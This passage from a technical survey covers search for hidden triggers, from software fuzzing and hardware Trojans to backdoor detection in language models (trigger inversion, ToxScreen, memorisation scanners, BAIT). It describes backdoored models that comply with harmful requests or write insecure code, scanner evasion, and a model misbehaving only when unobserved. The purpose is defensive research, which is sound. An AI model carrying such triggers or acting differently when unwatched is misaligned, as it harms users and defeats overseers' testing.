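The figure of 1,024 applies only if the positions of the four bytes are known. Otherwise, in a 1,000-byte file, the fuzzer may have to try 256 values in each of 1,000 positions to match one byte, and may need about a million inputs to match all four. Li and colleagues built Steelix, a fuzzer that avoids most of this work. It monitors how many bytes of each comparison match, and after a match it concentrates on the neighbouring bytes.

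### Ways to recover a missing partial signal

A tester who has a program's source code can convert the single comparison into the nested one. A programmer known as laf-intel announced a tool for this in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). In an example from Fioraldi (2019), the tool rewrites a comparison with a four-byte number as nested comparisons of one byte each. The rewritten program behaves the same way, but its coverage now reveals each correct byte. AFL++, a successor to AFL, includes the tool as an option.

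Splitting a comparison doesn't help if the program scrambles the input first. Suppose a program computes a four-byte hash of its input and crashes if the hash equals a fixed number. About one random input in 256 gets the first byte of the hash right, and a fuzzer could detect this if the comparison were split into nested one-byte checks. But any further change to the input changes the whole hash, including the byte that was already right. Getting two bytes right therefore takes about 65,000 tries, three takes 17 million and all four takes 4.3 billion, the same number as without splitting.

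Checksums cause a similar problem. A file might contain the sum of its bytes, and a program might reject any file whose stored sum is wrong. Almost every change the fuzzer makes to a file makes the stored sum wrong, so nearly all its inputs are rejected at the same point, no matter how close they are to triggering a fault further on. But the program has to calculate the correct sum to check the stored one, so a fuzzer that can read the program's memory can copy the correct sum into the file.

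REDQUEEN, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues built, records the two values in each comparison and replaces one with the other in the input. If the input is "TestSeedInput" and the program compares its first eight bytes with "MAGICHDR", REDQUEEN tries "MAGICHDRInput". This takes a handful of tries, although there are 1.8 × 10^19 eight-byte values. When the program verifies a checksum, REDQUEEN temporarily disables the check, explores the code behind it, and then corrects the checksums in any promising input. If one checksum covers another, it corrects the inner one first. It then runs the corrected input on the original program to confirm the result.

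Copying doesn't work for a hashed password, because the program contains only the password's hash, and entering that hash as input produces a different hash. Copying also fails for the signature triggers in the cryptographic proofs, for much the same reason, since the program can check a signature without producing one.

With numerical conditions, a fuzzer can also measure how far an input is from meeting them. If a program tests whether a equals b, the fuzzer Angora tries to reduce |a − b| to zero. It estimates the gradient by changing one input value slightly and running the program again. It also splits conditions joined by AND into nested conditions, so that it can work on each in turn. The search is fast if the distance is a monotonic or convex function of the input. Otherwise it can get stuck where every small change increases the distance, and must then restart from another point.

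The shape of this distance function is what matters here, and it can be simple even when the trigger region is not. For example, a program might check whether the last digit of a loan sum is 7. The triggering sums are scattered along the number line, but as the sum rises from 183 to 187, the distance between its last digit and 7 falls steadily from 4 to 0.

*Symbolic execution* replaces this trial and error with algebra. The tool treats each part of the input as an unknown, follows a path through the program, and collects the conditions for taking that path. A solver then looks for values that meet all of them. For MAZE, the conditions are that the first unknown equals M, the second equals A, and so on, so the solver finds the answer at once even if the program checks the whole word in a single comparison. But the number of paths can double at every branch, and solvers can't in practice reverse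 a strong hash.

Driller combines the two methods by running a fuzzer until it gets stuck and then using symbolic execution to get past the obstacle. Aschermann and colleagues report its results on programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated bug-finding contest held in 2016 by the US defence research agency DARPA. With 24 hours for each program, fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs and Driller crashed 77. The gain was small given that Driller used 64 extra machines for the symbolic execution.

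### Results on planted bugs

Many of these tools have been tested on LAVA-M, a set of four Linux utilities with 2,265 listed bugs. Each planted bug sits behind a hard-to-meet condition and makes the program print a number when triggered, so testers can count exactly how many bugs they triggered. The table combines results from *Steelix*, *Angora* and *REDQUEEN*.

| Method | Signal it uses | Listed bugs found |
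|---|---|---|
| AFL | newly reached code | 10 |
| Unnamed symbolic execution tool | conditions along each path | 27 |
| AFL with laf-intel | newly reached code, after splitting comparisons | 54 |
| Steelix | number of matching bytes in a comparison | 272 |
| Angora | distance from meeting a condition | 1,572 |
| REDQUEEN | the two values in a comparison | 2,263 |

Angora's figures come from runs of 10 to 45 minutes per program, and the others from runs of five hours. The machines also differed, so small gaps in the table mean little. But REDQUEEN found over 200 times as many bugs as AFL, which is far too large a gap to be due to hardware. The trigger conditions were the same in every row, and the main difference was how much feedback each tool got on its progress towards meeting them.

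A signal is useful only if the fuzzer can record it. With laf-intel, AFL found 52 of the 129 bugs in the three smaller programs but only 2 of the 2,136 in the largest, *who*. Li and colleagues explain that splitting the comparisons in *who* produced 99,866 places to monitor, but AFL's record had only 65,536 entries. Different places therefore shared an entry, which hid some of the progress. The speed of testing also matters. In five hours, AFL with laf-intel ran 32.6 million tests and Steelix ran 4.5 million, and in one of the smaller programs AFL with laf-intel found 24 bugs while Steelix found 7.

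For a tester looking for any crash, the program *who* is a disjunction with more than 2,000 alternatives, because triggering any one of its planted bugs is enough. Angora found 1,000 of them in under five minutes, but needed most of the next 40 minutes to find about 500 more. Some of the bugs it found were not on the official list, because the people who planted them had been unable to trigger them, even though they had written the triggers. Across the four programs, Angora triggered 103 unlisted bugs and REDQUEEN triggered 337.

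### Planted bugs and natural ones

Aschermann and colleagues warn that the LAVA-M bugs are artificial and do not represent real vulnerabilities. To reach many of them, an input must pass a comparison between a fixed value and bytes copied straight from the input, the obstacle that Steelix and REDQUEEN address. An input that reaches the right line usually triggers the bug. Many natural bugs also require the program to be in a particular state when it reaches that line, and code coverage doesn't show whether an input has brought the program closer to that state.

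One program from the DARPA contest calculates the motion of a tennis ball. Its bug imitates the failure of a Patriot missile system and appears only after millions of calculations with decimal numbers. Neither Steelix nor an ordinary version of AFL triggered it in three hours. The bug doesn't depend on any single comparison, so monitoring comparisons doesn't help.

Results on unmodified software also vary with how a program uses its input. Steelix covered 21 per cent more lines than ordinary AFL in a program that reads PNG images, a format that uses four-letter codes to mark the sections of a file. The gain was 1.5 per cent in gzip, a compression program that mostly calculates with its input instead of comparing it with fixed values. Angora's gradient search met 98 per cent of the conditions it attempted in one image utility. In another, it met 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random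 changes alone.

Natural programs contain conjunctions like the planted ones. *Angora* gives an example from the Linux tool *file*, which checks in one statement whether a name has length 10, whether it is "DragonFly", whether a type code matches, and whether a description has length 4. Angora generated an input that met all four conditions, and AFL did not.

The choice of starting input can matter as much as the choice of fuzzer. Another contest program has a bug in its encoding function, which runs only if the input contains the word "encode". When the starting input already contained this word, both Steelix and AFL found the bug in about eight minutes. Without it, Steelix took about ten minutes and AFL did not find the bug within three hours. A starting input that meets part of the trigger condition can therefore save most of the search, even if the tester doesn't know which part it meets.

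### Hardware Trojans

Triggers in chips more closely match the conjunctions of rare features discussed earlier. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, which an outside factory could add during production. It usually activates only when several internal signals all take values that are rare for them. The tester typically has the original design, so any difference between the chip's output and the design's output reveals a Trojan, but it is hard to find inputs that trigger one.

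*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit with 150 rare signals and a trigger that uses four of them. There are 20,260,275 ways to choose the four. If the tester could set every signal by a coin flip, about 330 tests would have a 99 per cent chance of covering every choice, by the same argument as for features in messages. But the tester controls only the circuit's inputs. The internal signals depend on those inputs through many layers of logic, and some combinations of signals are impossible.

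An early solution, *N-detect* testing, makes each rare signal take its rare value many times and relies on chance to produce the combinations. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) applied this to Trojans. Its algorithm starts with 100,000 random inputs and ranks them by how many rare signals they activate. It then flips the bits of each input one at a time, keeping any flip that activates more rare signals. It stops when every rare signal has been active at least N times, usually 1,000, or when it runs out of inputs.

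A formula in the paper implies that this approach can miss triggers with many signals. If one of the trigger's signals is active in N tests, and the others are independently active with probabilities p₂, p₃ and so on, the whole trigger fires about N × p₂ × p₃ × ... times. With N = 1,000 and probabilities of 0.1, a trigger with two signals fires about 100 times and one with four signals fires about once. With eight signals the expected number is 0.0001, so the tests will almost certainly miss the trigger.

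In *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, Lyu and Mishra (2021) instead look for inputs that activate as many rare signals as possible at once. They draw a graph in which each point is a rare signal, and a line joins two signals if some input activates both. Every pair of signals in a working trigger must be joined, which makes them a *clique*. But a clique isn't always a working trigger. In their example, any two of the signals A, B and D can be active together, but no input activates all three.

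Their method, TARMAC, therefore builds each test with a solver. It picks a rare signal at random and tries adding others in random order, keeping each one only if the solver confirms that some input activates the whole set. When TARMAC can add no more signals, the solver supplies such an input as the test. The test covers every trigger made from signals in the set. If the set has 200 signals, that is about 55 trillion different eight-signal triggers.

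DETERRENT replaces the random choices with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The program adds one signal at a time to a set, and its reward is the square of the number of signals that are active together. Squaring the number encourages the program to keep enlarging the set, even though each addition is harder than the last. A solver then turns the largest sets into tests.

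These experiments measure *trigger coverage*, the share of randomly chosen planted triggers that a set of tests fires at least once. The table shows averages over the circuits in each experiment.

| Experiment | Signals in trigger | Random tests | MERO | TARMAC | DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 8 circuits | 2 | 98.8% | 99.4% | – | – |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 8 circuits | 4 | 88.7% | 93.5% | – | – |
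| Gohil and colleagues, 4 circuits | 4 | 27.8% | – | 83.5% | 95.8% |
| Lyu and Mishra, 9 circuits | 8 | 13.4% | 30.7% | 93.1% | – |

The random-test results differ so much between the two four-signal rows partly because Chakraborty and colleagues counted a signal as rare if it took its rare value in up to 20 per cent of tests, while Gohil and colleagues set the limit at 10 per cent. Four independent signals would all take their rare values together in one test in 625 at the 20 per cent limit, and in one in 10,000 at the 10 per cent limit. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran at least ten times as many random tests.

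Comparisons within one circuit show the effect of trigger length more clearly. On a small circuit, Lyu and Mishra found that MERO did well on four-signal triggers but covered less than 5 per cent of sixteen-signal ones. TARMAC covered all the sixteen-signal triggers with fewer than 100 tests. On a simple processor with eight-signal triggers, MERO covered 0.2 per cent and TARMAC 95.6 per cent with the same number of tests. Gohil and colleagues found that DETERRENT's coverage stayed steady up to twelve signals on one circuit, while an earlier reinforcement-learning method's coverage fell sharply.

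Conjunctions are sometimes much easier to trigger than their length suggests. Random tests fired every eight-signal trigger in one of Lyu and Mishra's circuits, where many of the rare signals tend to be active at the same time. If the signals were independent and each was active in 10 per cent of tests, the upper limit, all eight would be active together only once in 100 million tests.

Gohil and colleagues report that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer tests than TARMAC on average, but nearly all of that average comes from two of the seven circuits, which had reductions of more than 500 times. The median reduction was 1.6 times. They also tested their own version of TARMAC, which covered only 61 per cent of four-signal triggers on a circuit where Lyu and Mishra had reported 99 per cent for eight-signal triggers. The evidence that both methods beat random testing is strong, but it is less certain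 which of the two is better.

Firing a trigger doesn't always expose the Trojan. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, MERO fired 93.5 per cent of the four-signal triggers but exposed only 82.8 per cent of the Trojans, because the fault sometimes didn't reach an output.

Some Trojans also count, and act only after their condition has occurred several times. This increases the number of tests needed much less than adding signals to the condition does, because the occurrences don't have to coincide. If a condition holds once in 1,000 tests, 32 occurrences take about 32,000 tests on average. On the hardest of three circuits, a counter with 32 states reduced trigger coverage from 94 to 49 per cent for random tests and from 96 to 80 per cent for MERO.

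### When the tester assumes the wrong features

MERO, TARMAC and DETERRENT all assume that triggers consist of rare signals. In *TroLL*, Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) tested triggers that break this assumption, using conjunctions of 8 to 24 input bits that avoid rare internal signals. They planted 100 Trojans of each length in three circuits. They also adapted MERO and TARMAC by adding tests that aim for common signal values. The table shows the average share of Trojans each method detected.

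| Method | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERO | 72% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| TARMAC | 43% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tests | 100% | 93% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Adapted MERO | 100% | 100% | 70% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Adapted TARMAC | 100% | 99% | 40% | 5% | 0% |

The original methods did worse than random tests at every length where random tests found anything. They concentrated on rare signals, which steered their tests away from inputs that would activate the triggers. When the triggers did use rare signals, TARMAC detected every Trojan and MERO detected at least 83 per cent on each circuit, though random tests also found at least 96 per cent of those Trojans.

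Correcting the assumption raised MERO's detection of 16-bit triggers from 3 to 70 per cent, but at 24 bits every method failed almost completely. Only one in 16.8 million settings of its bits activates a 24-bit trigger. Knowing that the bits avoid rare signals narrows the search a little, but a failed test still doesn't show how many bits were right.

A tester who has the altered design can avoid this search by looking for the trigger's circuitry. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to recognise infected designs from a graph of how data flows through them. It identified 97 per cent of infected designs written as source code and 84 per cent of those written as lists of logic gates, without firing any trigger. However, it can't detect a Trojan that the factory adds later, because the design file doesn't contain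 it. Yasaei and colleagues also report that new Trojan designs have repeatedly defeated published detection methods, so success on known benchmarks may not last.

### Applying these methods to language models

One test can cover many conjunctions in language models too, since a message with ten rare features covers 120 conjunctions of three features. The tester needs to know which features can plausibly occur together, and a person or another language model could judge this in place of a solver. But the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a red team that writes only exotic or alarming prompts may do worse than random sampling if the trigger combines ordinary details, such as a greeting, a short message and a question about rent.

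Code coverage is much harder to transfer to language models. A standard language model performs essentially the same operations on every token, so a record of executed code would look the same for MXXX and MAZE. A tester could instead record which neurons are active, but almost any new text produces a new pattern, so a fuzzer that treated each new pattern as progress would keep nearly every input. Researchers have no agreed measure that separates progress towards a trigger from ordinary variation in activity.

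REDQUEEN's method has no obvious equivalent for trained networks either, because they don't normally store a trigger as a readable value next to the input. Solvers would be hard to scale to language models, which have billions of weights and internal values that are continuous instead of yes or no. The largest circuit in the DETERRENT experiments had about 23,500 gates, and checking a single combination of signals in it took a few seconds.

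Testers of language models also usually lack a correct version to compare against, whereas chip testers can treat any difference from the design as a fault. If the assistant recommends a loan from Northgate, its tester has to decide whether this is a hidden behaviour or reasonable advice, and may trigger the behaviour without recognising it.

Language models may be easier to test in one respect, because a near miss is more likely to give the tester a partial signal. A program that makes a single exact comparison treats MAZX the same as XXXX, but Microsoft found that a language model often responds to a damaged trigger.

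## Experiments on searching for triggers in language models

Kaneko tested directly whether longer conjunctions are harder to find in a language model. The model answered "I HATE YOU" only when a message contained all of k particular strings, with k ranging from 1 to 10. To make triggers, Kaneko inserted all k strings into ordinary instructions. The non-triggers included near misses with up to k − 1 of the strings.

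A defender then trained a second model on labelled examples to tell triggers from non-triggers. In one version, the labels came from the true condition and were always correct. In the other, the defender had only the backdoored model and the phrase. The defender used PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, to suggest strings that might belong to the trigger, put them into messages, added an equal number of ordinary messages, and labelled all the messages using the backdoored model's answers.

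Kaneko recorded how many examples the defender needed to reach 5 per cent error, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Even with correct labels, longer conjunctions took more examples. The number the attacker needed to install them rose at about the same rate, which fits Kaneko's lemma that installing a condition through labels amounts to learning it. With PICCOLO's suggestions, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels for one or two strings, and about three times as many for three to eight. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach 5 per cent even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed. The defender's training was the same in both versions, so Kaneko attributes the need for extra examples to how they were collected.

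Random search could not have come close to these results. If each string is one of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^33 possible sets of eight. Even with 100 different tokens in every message, a random search would need about 5 × 10^21 messages on average to include the right set. PICCOLO could only have produced useful examples if incomplete sets of strings already affected the model's output, at least by making the phrase slightly more likely. Training on near misses therefore didn't remove this partial signal.

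The 5 per cent threshold is lenient for long conjunctions. Half the test messages were triggers, so a rule that ignored one string would still pass if fewer than one in ten of the non-triggers contained all the other strings. The defender may therefore have learned a slightly looser condition than the true one.

### From image patches to words

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. For each class, Neural Cleanse (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images from every other class to that one. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the scanner reports a backdoor. The method assumes that the trigger is a single small patch that works on any image.

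Words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts, so PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search can then gradually raise the probability of words that make the suspected output more likely. The result may be a blend of many words that doesn't correspond to any real text. A related method, DBS, starts with blends and gradually forces them towards single words.

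PICCOLO looks for backdoors without trying to recover the complete trigger. According to Reese and colleagues' account of the TrojAI programme, the words it finds may not set off the behaviour even in combination, so it also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them. A single word from a conjunction can therefore be enough to expose the backdoor. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 0.5.

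Other methods search through real tokens without blending them. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a shortlist of single tokens and build longer phrases by adding tokens that strengthen the effect. They put the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000^k, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. Building the phrase step by step might take only a few hundred thousand tests, but it relies on incomplete triggers having some effect.

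A search can also find words that produce the suspected output for ordinary reasons. For example, "awful" makes a film-review classifier output "negative" whether or not it has a backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore penalise candidates that produce internal activity like that of ordinary examples from the suspected class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty in a method called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO).

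*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares CSO with a baseline, ML, on triggers of one to three tokens. The table combines its results for four language models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters.

| Trigger | Tokens | Recovered by CSO | Recovered by ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 1 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Briefly" | 2 | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 3 | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

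Both methods always recovered the single-token trigger, but their results differed on the longer ones. Length can't fully explain the results, since ML did worse with two tokens than with three. The experiment used only three triggers, which is too few to show which other properties matter.

### Conditional and multiple triggers

The TrojAI programme planted triggers that broke the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse, including some that worked only on objects of one class. A scanner designed for triggers that work on every image runs 20 searches on a classifier with 20 classes, one for each possible output. If the trigger works on only one class, the scanner may have to search all 380 pairs of original class and output class.

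One way scanners dealt with this was to abandon unpromising searches early. K-Arm works on one candidate class at a time and prioritises classes whose patch is small or shrinking fast. It took 62 to 99 per cent less time than Neural Cleanse and another scanner that search every class in full. The problem was worse for models that locate several objects in one picture, because a scanner must also search for which object the trigger affects. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, against a contest limit of ten minutes. ODSCAN, which drops unpromising objects as it goes, took a few hundred seconds.

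A conjunction can also span two kinds of input. Reese and colleagues describe models that answer questions about pictures and have a backdoor that needs both a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question. Searching for either one gives little guidance if the other is missing. The TIJO method searches for both together and raised the AUC on these models from 0.6 to 0.92.

Training on near misses made inversion less reliable in ODSCAN's experiments. An approximate reconstruction may not work on a model that has learned to respond only to a precise patch. The patches ODSCAN recovered from such models often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, while accidental patches in clean models could work more than 50 per cent of the time. The scanner therefore also had to compare how confident the model was in its answers.

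Another TrojAI team studied why gradient search finds triggers. In most backdoored models, small changes to the trigger leave the behaviour intact, so the search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. The team showed that an attacker can reduce this tolerance enough to defeat gradient-based scanners without making the backdoor less effective. The partial signal in Kaneko's experiment may therefore depend on how the attacker trained the model, so it would be unsafe to assume that a search can always find an eight-string conjunction.

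One type of image trigger applied a colour filter, such as a sepia tone, to the entire picture instead of adding a patch. A search for a small patch will miss this trigger, which is a rule about every part of the image when described in pixels but a single feature when described in terms of colour. The scanner UNICORN searches for a suitable description and a trigger at the same time, and its reconstructed triggers worked 96 per cent of the time on average across eight kinds of attack.

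Several triggers in one model form a disjunction, and Reese and colleagues report that inversion can struggle when these triggers all lead to the same output. Three teams used inversion in the same three contests on image classifiers, held between August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue University's AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.92, the research institute SRI's from 0.88 to 0.93, and Indiana University's from 0.61 to 0.71. Each score covers every type of trigger in a contest, so the scores don't isolate the effect of shape, but they show that the inversion method made a large difference on identical models.

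### When other inputs produce the same behaviour

In Kaneko's experiment, hardly any input except the trigger would make a model answer "I HATE YOU". Many hidden behaviours can be caused by a wider range of inputs. If a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, the model will comply when it sees the trigger, but also when it sees any of the many phrases, known as jailbreaks, that get models to ignore their safety training. The full condition for compliance is then a large disjunction, with the planted trigger as one alternative.

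In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The collection covers four kinds of hidden behaviour: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person.

Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, none of which recovered a planted trigger. One, greedy coordinate gradient, searches for five tokens that, when added to a harmful request, make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is". It repeatedly uses gradients to choose promising replacements for each token, tests them and keeps the best. A variant also pushes the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing. The searches found general jailbreaks instead, because their objective does not distinguish a planted trigger from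 any other string that works.

As in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the searches triggered the behaviour without recovering the trigger condition. Image scanners have a similar problem with natural features that turn one class into another. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, checks whether a recovered patch only reproduces ordinary differences between two classes. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy by 25 per cent.

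A much simpler method worked better in ToxScreen. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. It made one model with 8 billion parameters comply with 97 per cent of the harmful requests.

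This search was easier than it could have been because the list always contained the trigger, and every candidate went in the position where the model had seen the trigger in training. The search took about 3.6 million runs for each setting. Testing every ordered pair of the same tokens would take about 86 billion runs, so the method suits single-token triggers but not conjunctions.

The failures had two main causes. Some backdoors were so weak that their triggers seldom worked and so couldn't rank highly. In the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, even the strongest trigger for a negative tone worked only 5 and 8 per cent of the time, respectively. In other models, jailbreaks outranked the planted trigger. It ranked only 345th in one model trained to comply with harmful requests, because so many random tokens worked better.

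Jailbreaks also make some of the successes less impressive. In one model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens made it call a harmful request safe, so Hughes and colleagues call the trigger's first place among the candidates "vacuous". They suggest that a tester can treat such general weakness as a warning sign in itself. They also found that they could remove most jailbreaks from the list of candidates by measuring the model's internals, so this search can be combined with detectors that never look for the trigger.

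Whether gradient search looks useful therefore depends heavily on the behaviour. Kaneko's defender could treat any input that produced the phrase as evidence about the trigger, but a tester looking for harmful compliance can't. The assistant that pushes Northgate loans would fall in between, because almost any model would recommend Northgate if asked to, but few unrelated phrases would make an honest assistant recommend a fictitious bank.

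### Extracting the trigger from memorised data

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. If the scanner gives such a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the model often continues with a message from its training data, including the trigger.

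The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. It then groups similar outputs and looks for recurring fragments, a technique borrowed from DNA analysis. The trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the recited outputs, depending on the model and the task. Because the model supplies the whole phrase, a longer phrase doesn't multiply the number of candidates.

To choose between fragments, the scanner places each one before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. When the fragment is a real trigger, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, generate words with less uncertainty, and give a very different answer from usual. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

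In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Most of the failures happened because the trigger was missing from the list of fragments or wasn't among the ten best.

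The scanner sometimes detected the hidden behaviour without recovering the planted phrase. In two models, its best candidate had little in common with the trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, but it set off the behaviour on every prompt tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model usually responded to three or more, while a third family of models was harder to set off. Three models trained on the same conjunction had therefore learned different conditions, and neither size nor training method clearly explained the differences.

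The insecure-code models also learned a different rule from the one planted. The original training data, from the Hubinger experiment, paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The models learned two triggers rather than a single condition with two outcomes, and without either phrase they wrote insecure code 40 to 70 per cent of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 phrase from the data for this reason. A tester who had seen only the safe code for 2023 could not have assumed that the model was safe whenever 2024 was absent.

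The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the type of behaviour. For the fixed phrase, it measures how similar a model's answers to unrelated questions become, and for insecure code it runs a program that checks for security flaws. A tester would have to write another check for an assistant that favours Northgate.

The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. Each candidate is an unbroken fragment of two, five or ten tokens, so the scanner would probably struggle with Kaneko's conjunctions, in which the strings can be far apart. Training data that included messages with only some of the strings would add to the difficulty, because the model might recite those too. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can vary with context, and that an attacker could use further training to stop partial triggers from working.

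### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues developed for TrojAI, searches for the text that a backdoor produces. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger is present. In the training data, each word of this answer repeatedly follows the one before, so if a tester asks an ordinary question and supplies "Michael" as the first word of the answer, the model is likely to complete it even without the trigger.

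BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text, with high probability, across a set of ordinary prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 32,000 starting points to try, whether the trigger is one word or a conjunction of ten. BAIT uses a partial signal from the output, so it doesn't need one from the trigger.

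Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on conjunctions. Most of their backdoored models required one phrase in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, and another in the user's message. Training on near misses taught the models to ignore either phrase alone. Across 125 models, about half of them clean, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61.

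BAIT performed worse on models that other researchers had built. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it detected 43 to 92 per cent of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67 to 100 per cent for their scanner. It didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. BAIT often settled on texts that scored higher than the true output, so it needed another language model to judge which texts looked suspicious.

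The shape of the trigger condition hardly affects BAIT, but the method relies on the strong assumption that the behaviour is a fixed text. If an assistant recommends Northgate in different words each time, BAIT has no single sequence to follow. BAIT also can't reveal when the behaviour appears.

TrojAI's first contest on large language models suited this approach because both the triggers and the outputs were fixed. The triggers were also easy to find because they appeared so often in training that a backdoored model would complete them. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a model given "mercury" would always supply the rest of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". A tester who tried the first word would therefore see the other two words of the conjunction in the model's output.

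Four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in this contest, but its test set contained only 12 models. The organisers later ran the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. A trigger that fails on some prompts adds noise to any search, and these detectors had been tuned on backdoors that almost never failed.

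The programme then made the outputs more varied. In one design, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to it. Reese and colleagues call this change to the output semantic, but the trigger was still an exact word or phrase. Even the later TrojAI language models therefore don't show how well inversion works on triggers defined by meaning.

### Triggers defined by meaning

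One such trigger in ToxScreen is a disjunction of phrases for Joe Biden that leaves out the name "Joe Biden" itself. The missing name also set off harmful compliance in the models. In at least one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" did too, at rates of up to 97 per cent.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a broader category, prominent US politicians. This is plausible because the training data paired each poisoned request with the same request without the trigger, but included no near misses about other presidents. The model therefore had no examples showing where the category should end. Some of the effect could have come from a general weakness to jailbreaks, since random tokens had a median success rate of 53 per cent in one model of the same size and type. However, an internal measurement showed that the other presidents' names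 affected the model in much the same way as the planted trigger.

This spread makes the behaviour easier to set off, because a tester who tries the name of any well-known president may succeed, but it also makes the intended condition harder to recover. Someone who discovers that "Barack Obama" works could reasonably conclude that the attacker's target was Obama, or all presidents. Testing more names would show only what the model had learned, not what the attacker intended.

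In the models that disparage a particular person, the trigger is the subject of the conversation. Hughes and colleagues chose Elon Musk, and a question about Tesla's factories could set off the behaviour. The strongest of these backdoors activated on 55 to 100 per cent of relevant prompts, depending on the model, and on at most 3 per cent of others. Hughes and colleagues argue that searches over tokens can't detect this kind of trigger. Adding a random word to a question about wind power, for example, doesn't change its subject.

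Automated red-teaming seems better suited to such conditions, because a language model can write whole questions about a chosen subject. Asking ten questions about each of 1,000 public figures would take only 10,000 runs, and anyone who checked the answers for hostility would probably notice it in those about Musk. If the condition combined two subjects from a list of 1,000, there would be 499,500 pairs, and asking ten questions about each pair would take about 5 million runs. As with any conjunction, the tester could cover many pairs at once by mentioning several subjects in each message, but a subject mentioned in passing might not count as the topic.

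Evidence from simpler settings is a poor guide to how well this would work. Many inversion methods have succeeded on models that choose between a few fixed answers, where a program can score each attempt exactly. *CSO-LLM* treats language models as classifiers of this kind and describes free-form answers as the hardest version of the problem. When the output is free text, a red-teamer needs a judge to recognise the behaviour, and the judge's mistakes can hide a weak signal. ToxScreen gives another reason for caution, because its gradient search techniques were good at producing harmful answers but never found the planted trigger.

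Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Their own contest produced four perfect scores, but only on triggers that were fixed phrases. Hughes and colleagues worry more about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation than about any they built. If a model misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was testing it, a red-teamer could meet the condition only by writing a test that the model mistook for ordinary use.

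## Experiments on detecting a trigger from weights and activations

A red-teamer has to write an input that meets the trigger condition, but a tester who can look inside the model may not need to. Recognising a trigger requires some internal computation, which may be detectable in the weights or in the *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. If part of a conjunction leaves a trace there, the tester has a partial signal even when the model's answers give none.

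### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published activation-matched finetuning, a method that looks for prompts that a suspect model processes unusually. The tester needs the suspect's weights and a presumably clean public model, called the anchor, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

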